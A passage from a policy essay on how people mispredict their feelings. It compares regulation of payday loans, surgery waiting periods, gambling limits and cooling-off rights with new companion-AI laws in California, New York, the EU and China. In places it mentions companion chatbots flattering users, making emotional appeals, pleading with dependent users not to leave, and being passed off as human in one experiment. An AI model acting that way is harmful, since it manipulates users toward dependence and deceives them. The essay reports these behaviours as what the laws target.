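| Renew a few times (up to 4) | 3½ | 3¼ |
| Renew 5 or more times | 4 | 1 (includes those who never repay) |

The definitions could account for much of the change, though borrowers may also have become better at repaying. The form counts renewals, but a customer who pays off a loan on Friday and takes out a new one on Monday may appear among those who paid on time. Wang and Burke note that in states that ban renewals, lenders write a new loan instead, and in Indiana about three quarters of borrowers were back within eight weeks. A customer who reads that nearly six in ten people pay on time could become more optimistic.

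Austin and Dallas went further than the state of Texas. They limited each loan to 20% of the borrower's monthly income and required borrowers to pay off a quarter of the original amount with each renewal. Lenders ignored the rules until the cities began enforcing them, some months after they took effect. Lending then fell by 61% in Austin and 44% in Dallas.

A bigger fall in borrowing is not necessarily better, since some people who went without a loan may have needed one to repair the car they drove to work. In Allcott and colleagues' model, banning payday loans leaves borrowers worse off, although the experts in the survey had slightly preferred bans. In some versions of the model, limits on repeat borrowing help borrowers by pushing them to repay as quickly as they would like to.

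### Waiting periods before surgery

A person deciding whether to have cosmetic surgery makes an affective forecast, for example that a new nose will make them happier for years. Regulators respond mainly by slowing the decision down.

In Britain, the General Medical Council's guidance requires doctors who offer cosmetic interventions to give patients the time and information they need to decide, but it doesn't specify a number of days. The Royal College of Surgeons of England recommends at least two weeks between the consultation and the operation. Australia has stricter rules. Since July 2023, the Medical Board of Australia has required two consultations before cosmetic surgery. After the patient consents, the surgeon must wait at least seven days before booking the operation or taking a deposit. For patients under 18 who want major surgery, the wait is three months.

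Both regulators were responding to unsafe practice and hard selling. The British guidance tells doctors not to use promotional tactics that could encourage an ill-considered decision, and the Australian rules followed a review of an industry in which patients had been injured. The Australian guidelines also require the doctor to discuss the patient's motives and whether their expectations are realistic, which comes close to checking a forecast, but they include no claim that patients generally expect too much.

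No trial seems to have compared patients who had to wait with patients who did not, so it is unknown whether these delays reduce regret. A delay ought to help someone who says yes in the excitement of a consultation or because a discount is about to end. It is less likely to help with focalism, because a patient can spend all seven days thinking only about the nose. The football fans described earlier had a month or two before their game and still pictured little else.

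The United States has a much older waiting period for sterilisation. Federal regulations allow public money to pay for the operation only if the patient is at least 21 and signed a consent form between 30 and 180 days earlier. For premature births and emergency abdominal surgery, the minimum wait is 72 hours. The government wrote these rules in the 1970s after revelations that publicly funded clinics had sterilised poor women, many of them Black, Latina or Native American, without proper consent. The rules were meant to prevent coercion, not to address mispredicted feelings.

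Hillis, Marchbanks and colleagues (1999), in *Poststerilization Regret*, followed American women for up to 14 years after sterilisation. The chance of expressing regret within that time was about 20% for women sterilised at 30 or younger and 6% for older women. This looks like projection bias, with younger women expecting their wishes about children to stay the same. But those wishes took years to change, so a woman will still want much the same things after a 30-day wait.

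The delay harms women who were sure all along. A woman who wants the operation straight after giving birth can miss it because she signed the form too late, lost her copy or went into labour early. *One-Year Follow-up of Women With Unfulfilled Postpartum Sterilization Requests* (Thurman and Janecek, 2010) found that 47% of women whose requests went unfulfilled were pregnant again within a year, compared with 22% of women who had not asked for sterilisation. Paperwork was only one reason requests went unfulfilled, so the waiting period did not cause all of those pregnancies. Critics also point out that women with private insurance do not have to wait, so a rule intended to protect poor women gives them less control over the timing than richer women have.

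Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how many people would change their minds during it. If 2 in 100 patients would reconsider a procedure within the month, the other 98 wait without benefit, and some of them lose their chance to have it. The case for waiting is strongest when the decision is permanent and postponing it does little harm, as with most cosmetic surgery.

### Limits that gamblers set in advance

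A gambler who intends to lose at most £20 may lose £200, partly because they didn't foresee how different the decision to stop would feel during a losing streak. Setting a limit beforehand lets gamblers make that decision while they are calmer.

Since October 2025, the Gambling Commission has required online gambling companies in Britain to prompt customers to set a financial limit before their first deposit. Companies must apply a request to lower the limit immediately. If a customer asks to raise it, the company must wait 24 hours and then get them to confirm. The rule delays only customers who want to loosen their own limit, so it treats a wish to gamble more as less trustworthy than a wish to gamble less. The Commission's stated purpose is to prevent gambling harm, particularly among vulnerable people, and it has no official theory of how people forecast their feelings.

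Inviting gamblers to set a deposit limit does not seem to reduce their losses. In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) randomly assigned 4,328 Finnish customers of an online gambling company to see either no prompt or a prompt to set a limit of any size when they joined or made their first deposit. Those who saw the prompt lost about as much as those who did not.

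A possible reason is that people base voluntary limits on the same mistaken forecasts the limits should guard against. A man who expects to lose £50 a month might set his limit at £300 to be safe, and not notice it until he is in trouble. If he could foresee that he would one day want to deposit £500, he would set a lower limit, but then he would hardly need the prompt. The same problem would arise for a new user of companion AI who is sure she will never want more than 20 minutes a day and sees no harm in a three-hour limit.

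Self-exclusion is for people who already know they have a problem. The British scheme GAMSTOP lets gamblers block themselves from all licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and they cannot end the block early. People who sign up have usually learned from experience what they will do if they keep access, like the payday borrowers who wanted help to stop.

Most evidence on self-exclusion compares people before and after they sign up. This overstates the benefit, because people tend to sign up at their worst moment and some would have improved anyway. *Effectiveness of At-Risk Gamblers' Temporary Self-Exclusion from Internet Gambling Sites* (Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues, 2019) reports a small randomised trial in France in which some gamblers excluded themselves for a week. Two weeks later, they were gambling as much as the others, but after two months they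 were less inclined to believe they couldn't stop. With so few participants, this could be chance, but it is one of the only hints from a trial that a short break can change someone's forecast about leaving.

### Rights to withdraw and cancel

The law can also let people undo a purchase instead of delaying it. Consumers in the European Union who buy something online have 14 days to withdraw from the contract without giving a reason, and since June 2026 sellers have had to let them do so on the same website or app. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission gives buyers three business days to cancel many sales made at their home.

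The EU's Consumer Rights Directive gives buyers 14 days to withdraw because online shoppers cannot see the goods before buying, and because door-to-door salespeople may surprise or pressure customers. An online shopper may mispredict what a coat will be like, and 14 days with it will correct the mistake. The same period would correct a wrong forecast of the first two weeks with an AI companion, but not a wrong forecast of the sixth month.

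Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed American sellers whose customers had a legal right to cancel, and the sellers reported that customers rarely used it. Many buyers were presumably satisfied. Others may have meant to cancel but missed the deadline, or may not have known about the right because sellers often make the notice hard to find in the paperwork.

Forgetting matters even more with subscriptions. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) examined the records of 7,752 gym members. Those with a monthly contract paid an average of more than $17 a visit, although they could have paid $10 a visit with passes. They had expected to go more often than they did. Members who cancelled did so an average of 2.3 months after their last visit.

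Easy cancellation would have saved some of those members money. The Federal Trade Commission tried to require it with a 2024 "click-to-cancel" rule, but an appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required step. A 2010 statute still requires online sellers to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges. These rules, too, are meant to prevent sellers from trapping customers, regardless of what the customers had expected to feel.

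Being able to change their minds can also make people less happy with what they have. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, had photography students choose one of two of their own prints to keep. Students who could swap it over the next few days liked their print less than students whose choice was final, and most had not expected this. Being able to swap seems to have kept them from making the best of what they had chosen. This is an argument against someone who is giving up a companion keeping the old account open just in case, because they may adjust more slowly while they can still go back.

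### A free product that people use every day

The errors in this table are ones the rules could correct, whether or not the regulator had them in mind.

| Product | Possible error | Instrument | Official reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Underestimating how hard it is to quit | Warning labels | Disease | Pictures raised quit attempts from 34% to 40% |
| Social media | Expecting to feel better than one will | Warning at login | Young people's health | None yet |
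| Payday loans | Underestimating repeat borrowing | Fee totals and typical outcomes | Debt | Borrowing fell 11% in a trial and 13% in Texas |
| Payday loans | Same | City limits on loans | Debt | Lending fell 44% and 61% |
| Cosmetic surgery | Overestimating lasting happiness | Delay of a week or more | Safety and hard selling | No trials |
| Sterilisation | Expecting one's wishes to stay the same | 30-day delay | Coercion | Does not address regret that takes years, and can block people who are sure |
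| Gambling | Underestimating the urge to continue | Limits chosen in advance | Gambling harm | Prompts did not reduce losses |
| Gambling | Same | Self-exclusion | Gambling harm | Little effect in one small trial |
| Online and doorstep sales | Misjudging the product | Right to withdraw | Unseen goods and sales pressure | Buyers rarely cancel |

Unlike most of these products, companion AI is often free, and refunds and fee totals don't help users who haven't paid. A company could instead show users how many hours they spend. Half an hour each evening comes to about 180 hours a year, and a company could display that total as easily as a lender can print $270 on an envelope. This would apply the part of the payday experiment that worked best. Nobody has tested it on companion AI, and people who enjoy those hours may be content with the total.

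A delay before first use is nearly pointless for a product people use daily, because the first conversation doesn't commit them to anything. Someone who came for help with a cover letter would have to wait over a decision they hadn't considered. A delay fits better when a user wants to loosen a limit they set earlier, as in the British gambling rules. Disclosure requirements are easier to adapt, because a company can repeat the information monthly, when the user has something new to compare it with, instead of at every login.

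Both the companion and its user change over time, which is the hardest difference to accommodate. A payday loan costs the same at the third renewal as at the first, so a disclosure made at the start stays true. A figure for how many users became dependent would describe people who used last year's version, and the product might behave differently by the time a new user reached the same stage. The figure could also be ambiguous in the same way as the Texas form. A company could publish an accurate number that made new users overconfident if it counted only current subscribers, or if it counted everyone who deleted the app and came back a week later as having left without difficulty.

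## What companion AI laws require and which errors they address

By December 2026, New York, California, Hawaii, the European Union and China had rules in force for companion AI, and nine more US states had passed laws that take effect in 2027. Most of the required notices state that the user is talking to an AI, which nearly everyone who opens a companion app already knows. China also requires warnings about depending too much on a companion, but none of the rules seems to require companies to tell users what leaving a companion is like. California and New York have recently added time limits and bans on flattery, but only for minors.

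### California's notices and time limits

SB 243, California's first companion AI law, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. Bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help are exempt. ChatGPT has many other uses, so the law probably covers it, though Shi and colleagues want the law to make this clear.

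The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human", but only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. An adult who downloads Replika already knows it is a chatbot, so they may never see the notice.

Companies must also tell users they know are minors that the chatbot is an AI and, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, remind them of this and suggest a break. They must tell all users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but they need not report how many users became dependent.

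In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law for under-18s, SB 1119. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The law (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026) sets default limits that only a parent can change. A child can talk to a companion for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and receives no push notifications. The companion can't use earlier conversations in later ones, with some exceptions for 16- and 17-year-olds.

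Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest in a child, discouraging breaks or encouraging "reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support". Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. The daily limit applies across all of a company's companions, so a child who reaches it could switch to another company's.

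The new law deletes SB 243's duties to known minors without setting a later date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on January 1, so the deletion would take effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the replacement duties don't start until July 1, 2027. For the six months in between, companies will apparently have no duty under either law to remind a child to take a break.

### New York's daily notice and its rules for minors

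New York's companion law, in effect since November 5, 2025, covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires the company to state, aloud or in writing, that the user "is not communicating with a human" at the start of an interaction and then at least every three hours. The company need not give the opening notice more than once a day. Adults must get these notices too, even when it is obvious that they are talking to a machine. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

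On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a separate act on minors, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers nearly any generative AI system that can hold a conversation. A research or customer service bot is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics.

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not provide to minors. A companion may not suggest that it is human or has human emotions, imply that it has a personal relationship with the user, make emotional appeals, flatter the user, or encourage secrecy or isolation. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

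The act's ban on using personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before, could directly affect incidental use. Suppose a 17-year-old asks an assistant for help with a cover letter and mentions that the job search is getting her down. When she returns the next evening, the assistant can't ask how she has been feeling since yesterday, though she can bring the subject up again herself.

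### Other states and the European Union

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that states had passed by September. The laws in California, Hawaii and New York were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington start in 2027. All twelve require some form of notice that the user is talking to an AI and a procedure for responding to suicidal users.

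Most of these laws also require reasonable measures to prevent emotional manipulation and dependence, but only for minors. Washington's law bars chatbots from claiming to be human to users of any age. Connecticut's is stricter about minors, and bars companies from offering them a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Companies whose AI systems interact with people must design them so that users learn, by their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. As in California, companies are exempt if this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

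Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. It might apply to a companion that pleads with a dependent user not to leave. But a regulator would have to show that significant harm was likely, which is difficult because the pleas in the best experiment delayed users' departure by about a minute.

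### China's duty to act on dependence

China's rules deal with dependence more directly. Five government bodies issued them on April 10, 2026, and the rules took effect on July 15. They cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, describes the aim as curbing emotional dependency.

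Just Security, an online law and policy journal, describes the main duties. Article 8 forbids companies from catering to users so excessively that it causes dependence or addiction or damages users' real relationships. Article 10 requires warnings about overdependence and guidance on emotional boundaries. Companies must tell every user directly that they are talking to an AI, and remind users of any age to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other human-like services.

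Xinhua adds that platforms must detect emotional distress and limit excessive use. Companies therefore have to watch for these problems instead of relying on users to foresee them. If a company warns a user about overdependence only after signs appear, the warning will come too late to influence the decision to start, but it could still help the user decide whether to continue.

### Fines and lawsuits

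Regulators have so far acted mostly on privacy, child safety and deception. In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million. It found that the company had lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data, had not explained its practices clearly and had not checked users' ages, none of which concerned dependence.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they test for harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from engagement and what they tell users and parents about the risks. The commission issued the orders under its power to study industries and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. In January 2025, advocacy groups had asked the commission to investigate Replika for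 deceptive marketing and for encouraging emotional dependence.

US states have also used their general consumer protection laws. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Kentucky had reportedly brought the first state lawsuit against a companion chatbot company, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

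### What the duties could correct

A notice can correct a forecast only if it covers something people would otherwise get wrong. They may be wrong about what the system is, how their use will develop or how leaving will feel. The table sorts the main duties by the error each could correct.

| Duty | Where it applies | Error it could correct |
|---|---|---|
| State that the system is an AI | All these laws, unless obvious in California and the EU | What the system is |
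| Don't claim to be human or to have emotions | California and New York, for minors | What the system is |
| State that companions may not suit some minors | California | How use develops, but only vaguely |
| Suggest a break during a long session | China; California, for minors | How use develops, slightly |
| Warn about overdependence | China | How use develops |
| Don't discourage breaks | California, for minors | How leaving feels, indirectly |
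| Limit daily use | California, for minors | None |
| Don't encourage dependence or emotional reliance | China; California, for minors | None |
| Respond to suicidal users, check ages | Most of these laws | None |

The required disclosures mostly identify the companion as an AI and contain little about how users may feel in the future. New York's and the EU's notices contain only that identification. California's statement about minors doesn't explain why a companion might be unsuitable. Only China's warning about overdependence clearly concerns what may happen to the user.

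Telling users that the system is an AI still has some value, because a company could pass a chatbot off as a person, as De Freitas and colleagues did in one of their experiments. But users may know that a companion is software and still believe that it cares about them. Chen and colleagues found that this sense of real care is a main part of people's bonds with AI. The bans on claiming emotions address that belief, but a notice that the companion is "not a human" doesn't.

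Session reminders also miss much of the use that matters. Someone who talks to a companion for 2 hours and 50 minutes every evening totals about 1,030 hours a year without reaching a three-hour threshold. She would see China's two-hour reminder once an evening. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues would have seen neither reminder, because their sessions lasted ten minutes at most.

Some duties reduce the error without making users better at forecasting. In the projection bias example, the new user's pain at losing her companion would grow from 10 to 60 points, so she underestimated the later pain by 30. If design rules limited her attachment so that the later pain reached only 30 points, she would underestimate it by 12, since 0.6 × (10 − 30) = −12.

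Lawmakers have not explained these duties as ways to correct forecasting errors. *A Victory for Children*, a press release on Adam's Law from Senator Steve Padilla's office, emphasises suicide and self-harm, and also mentions manipulative replies that foster reliance and isolation. A design rule doesn't need a theory of forecasting to justify it, because a companion's plea not to leave can harm even a child who expected it.

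### Does it help to remind people that it is an AI?

Nobody seems to have tested the notices these laws require by showing them to some companion users and not others for several weeks. Related experiments suggest that knowing a reply came from an AI makes it somewhat less comforting, but they don't show that this knowledge prevents attachment.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but that people felt less heard when they learned a reply came from an AI. In the 15-minute experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who knew they were talking to a chatbot ended up lonelier than those who thought it was a person. But the label can also put people at ease. Raveendhran and Foulk found that people worry less about being judged by an AI than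 by a person.

People seem to become attached to a companion even when they know it is an AI. Participants in the four-week trial knew this and still grew sadder about parting from it. Frequent reminders might have slowed the attachment, but the trial did not test them. If reminders can influence whether people see a companion as a friend, they would probably have to come in the first few days, before that view settles.

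Reminders may also cause distress. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that people who knowingly confide in a chatbot gain little from being told that it isn't human. A reminder may make an isolated person feel even more alone if the chatbot is their only source of comfort. This argument is not a trial result, but it is plausible enough that regulators should test reminders before making them more frequent. A reminder would be worse than none if users took less comfort in the companion but wanted it just as much.

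### Proposals aimed at the forecast

Shi and colleagues object that SB 243 treats each conversation separately, although people's preferences change over weeks. They propose a notice when someone signs up to any chatbot, including a general assistant. It would explain that conversations may come to involve emotional support, that this may reduce the user's preference for human connection, and that AI is no substitute for that connection. Such a notice is much closer to a forecast than a statement that the chatbot is not human. Their 28-day trial measured this change in preference for human connection, though only in stated preferences.

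They also want the system to alert users when a conversation shifts from a task to emotional support. This would give incidental users a chance to notice the shift. The man who came for help with a cover letter would see the alert when he began to talk about how discouraged he felt.

False alarms could be a serious problem. Shi and colleagues cite reports that about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support. Suppose a detector catches 90% of emotional conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 27 of the 30 emotional ones and wrongly flag about 49 of the other 970. Nearly two thirds of the alerts would be false, and users would soon learn to ignore them. Most alerts would be correct only if the detector wrongly flagged fewer than about 3% of the other conversations.

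Their other proposals concern the product itself and could help users who never read a notice. Companies would stop optimizing emotional conversations to keep people online, limit what the AI remembers from one such conversation to the next, and prompt users to also share their worries with a friend, relative or professional. Large platforms would publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with more loneliness or less human contact.

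A company could instead publish what happened to earlier users. For every 100 people who started in a given month, it could report how many had stopped six months later, how many still used the companion daily, and how many had tried to cut down and failed. The figures would have to include people who left. They would describe an earlier version of the companion, so they would be a weaker guide than the one the speed daters had.

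A trial period could give companion users the kind of regular feedback that frequent payday borrowers seem to have learned from. At sign-up, the app would ask users how many minutes a day they expected to use it and how much they expected to miss it during a day without it. After a month, it would show their actual minutes beside the forecast, ask them to spend a day without the app, and let them rate how that felt. Someone who predicted 15 minutes a day and used it for 70 would see how much they had underestimated their use. The check-in should not come much later than a month, because by then attachment may make it hard to act on the results.

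Users could also choose a limit at the start, before they become attached. The Finnish gambling trial suggests that inviting them to set one might not help, but a modest default limit would not depend on new users' forecasts. Adults could lower it immediately and raise it after a 24-hour wait, as British gamblers can with deposit limits. Adam's Law also uses defaults, but only a parent can change them, which would make no sense for adults.

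These laws cover the decision to leave least. Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe the draft rules that China published in December 2025 as targeting addiction and other psychological harms. The draft required companion services to provide an easy way to leave and not to obstruct users who wanted to do so. Companies could also offer a month's pause, a gradual reduction in daily time, and a goodbye without emotional appeals. The new bans in California and New York would not protect an adult from such appeals.

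### A different notice for each error

A general warning that "AI companions can affect your emotions" would be true, but it wouldn't tell anyone which way to adjust their forecast. Someone who expects too much comfort needs to hear about the rest of their week. A notice at sign-up could read:

> Talking to this companion may make you feel better for a while. Most trials lasting several weeks have not found that it makes people less lonely. Before you start, write down what else you will do this week.

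The last sentence is based on the diary that made football fans' forecasts milder. The notice does not include a warning that the conversations will disappoint, because people who try a chatbot for 15 minutes usually find it at least as comforting as they expected.

Someone who underestimates their attachment may be right about the comfort. They need to know how other people's use developed, and to do something about it before their own does:

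> You may become more attached to this companion than you expect. Of every 100 people who started a year ago, X later tried to use it less and failed. Your limit is 30 minutes a day. You can lower it now.

The company would replace X with its own figure. No law described here requires it to collect that figure, so the notice would require a new reporting duty. The notice would also have to explain who counts as having failed.

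For a person who is afraid to leave, the same notice could make matters worse by confirming that leaving is hard. The notice on the cancellation page should acknowledge the pain and describe how it changes:

> You may miss this companion, especially in the first few days. Most people who left felt better within X weeks. You can pause for a month before deciding. If you feel unable to cope, you can contact a crisis line or someone you trust.

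Nobody has measured how long this recovery takes, so a company could not yet honestly give a number in the notice. To get one, it would have to follow people who had left, including those who took leaving badly and those who didn't answer its emails. Until it has that data, the notice should leave out the sentence about recovery.

The timing of these messages matters as much as their wording. "Most people felt better within a few weeks" could reassure a frightened user who wants to leave, but a newcomer might conclude that becoming attached carries no risk. The notice about limited benefits could also discourage a lonely person who already expects too little from software. A company should therefore not put all three messages on one sign-up page, though that would probably be the cheapest way to comply.

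### Objections

People stop reading notices they see too often. Someone in New York who talks to an AI companion every evening receives 365 notices a year that they aren't communicating with a human, but only the first tells them something new. A monthly total of their hours would give them new information each time, and may be a better first experiment than an elaborate warning about dependence.

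There is also little evidence that any of these notices would prevent dependence. Before settling on one wording, lawmakers could reasonably require companies to test different notices on random groups of users and publish the results. Companies can't test New York's notice this way within the state because they must show it to everyone.

A warning might keep away lonely people who would have benefited. In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 newcomers would each gain 4 points of well-being, and the other 50 would become dependent and each lose 40. A warning deters 200 of the newcomers. If it deters people at random, 10 of the 200 would have become dependent, so the warning prevents a loss of 400 points, but the other 190 people miss out on a total gain of 760. If 30 of the 200 would have become dependent, the warning prevents a loss of 1,200 points, and the others miss out on 680. In this example,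 the warning does more good than harm only if at least 19 of the people it deters would have become dependent. A notice that helps people set a limit avoids some of this problem because they can still use the companion. Deterred people would also miss out on less if, as most of the longer trials suggest, companions bring little lasting relief from loneliness.

In the United States, companies could challenge a required notice as compelled speech, as they have with the social media labels. The notice "This is an AI" easily qualifies as factual and uncontroversial, but "This may reduce your preference for human connection" is more open to challenge because companies could dispute the evidence. A company's own figure for how many users failed to cut down might be easier to defend, provided "failed to cut down" was clearly defined.

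New York's act restricts what companions may say to users, but several of the banned features are broadly worded or undefined, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press. Gluck asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", Levy reports. For example, a tutor that tells a pupil her essay has improved may be encouraging or flattering her, and a company that fears a $25,000 penalty may remove both kinds of comment.

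The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. Governor Newsom vetoed it out of a similar worry, that such broad restrictions might amount to a ban on minors using these tools at all. Connecticut has since adopted a rule much like the one he vetoed.

Large companies don't oppose every restriction. OpenAI, for example, supported Adam's Law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The lawyer Kandi Parsons says in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law* (2026) that companies generally prefer their competitors to face the same requirements, since safety controls cost money. She expects some groups to challenge stricter laws if they come close to infringing First Amendment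 rights.

Even a rule that protects only children raises civil liberties concerns, because a company has to find out who is a child. New York will require companies to check the age of adults before offering them features banned for children, and companies won't be able to rely on a user's own statement that they are an adult. They will have to offer at least one method that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company, and delete the information afterwards. California's law lets a company avoid checking by applying the children's protections, including the time limits, to adults too.

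Detecting dependence requires even more information. To send an alert when a conversation becomes emotional, or to warn someone who seems overdependent, a company has to analyse conversations that people may have had with software because no one else would know about them. Software on the user's phone could count minutes and send a monthly total without analysing the conversations. It couldn't distinguish a dependent user from someone practising Spanish for two hours a day, but either user could judge whether the total was more than they had intended.
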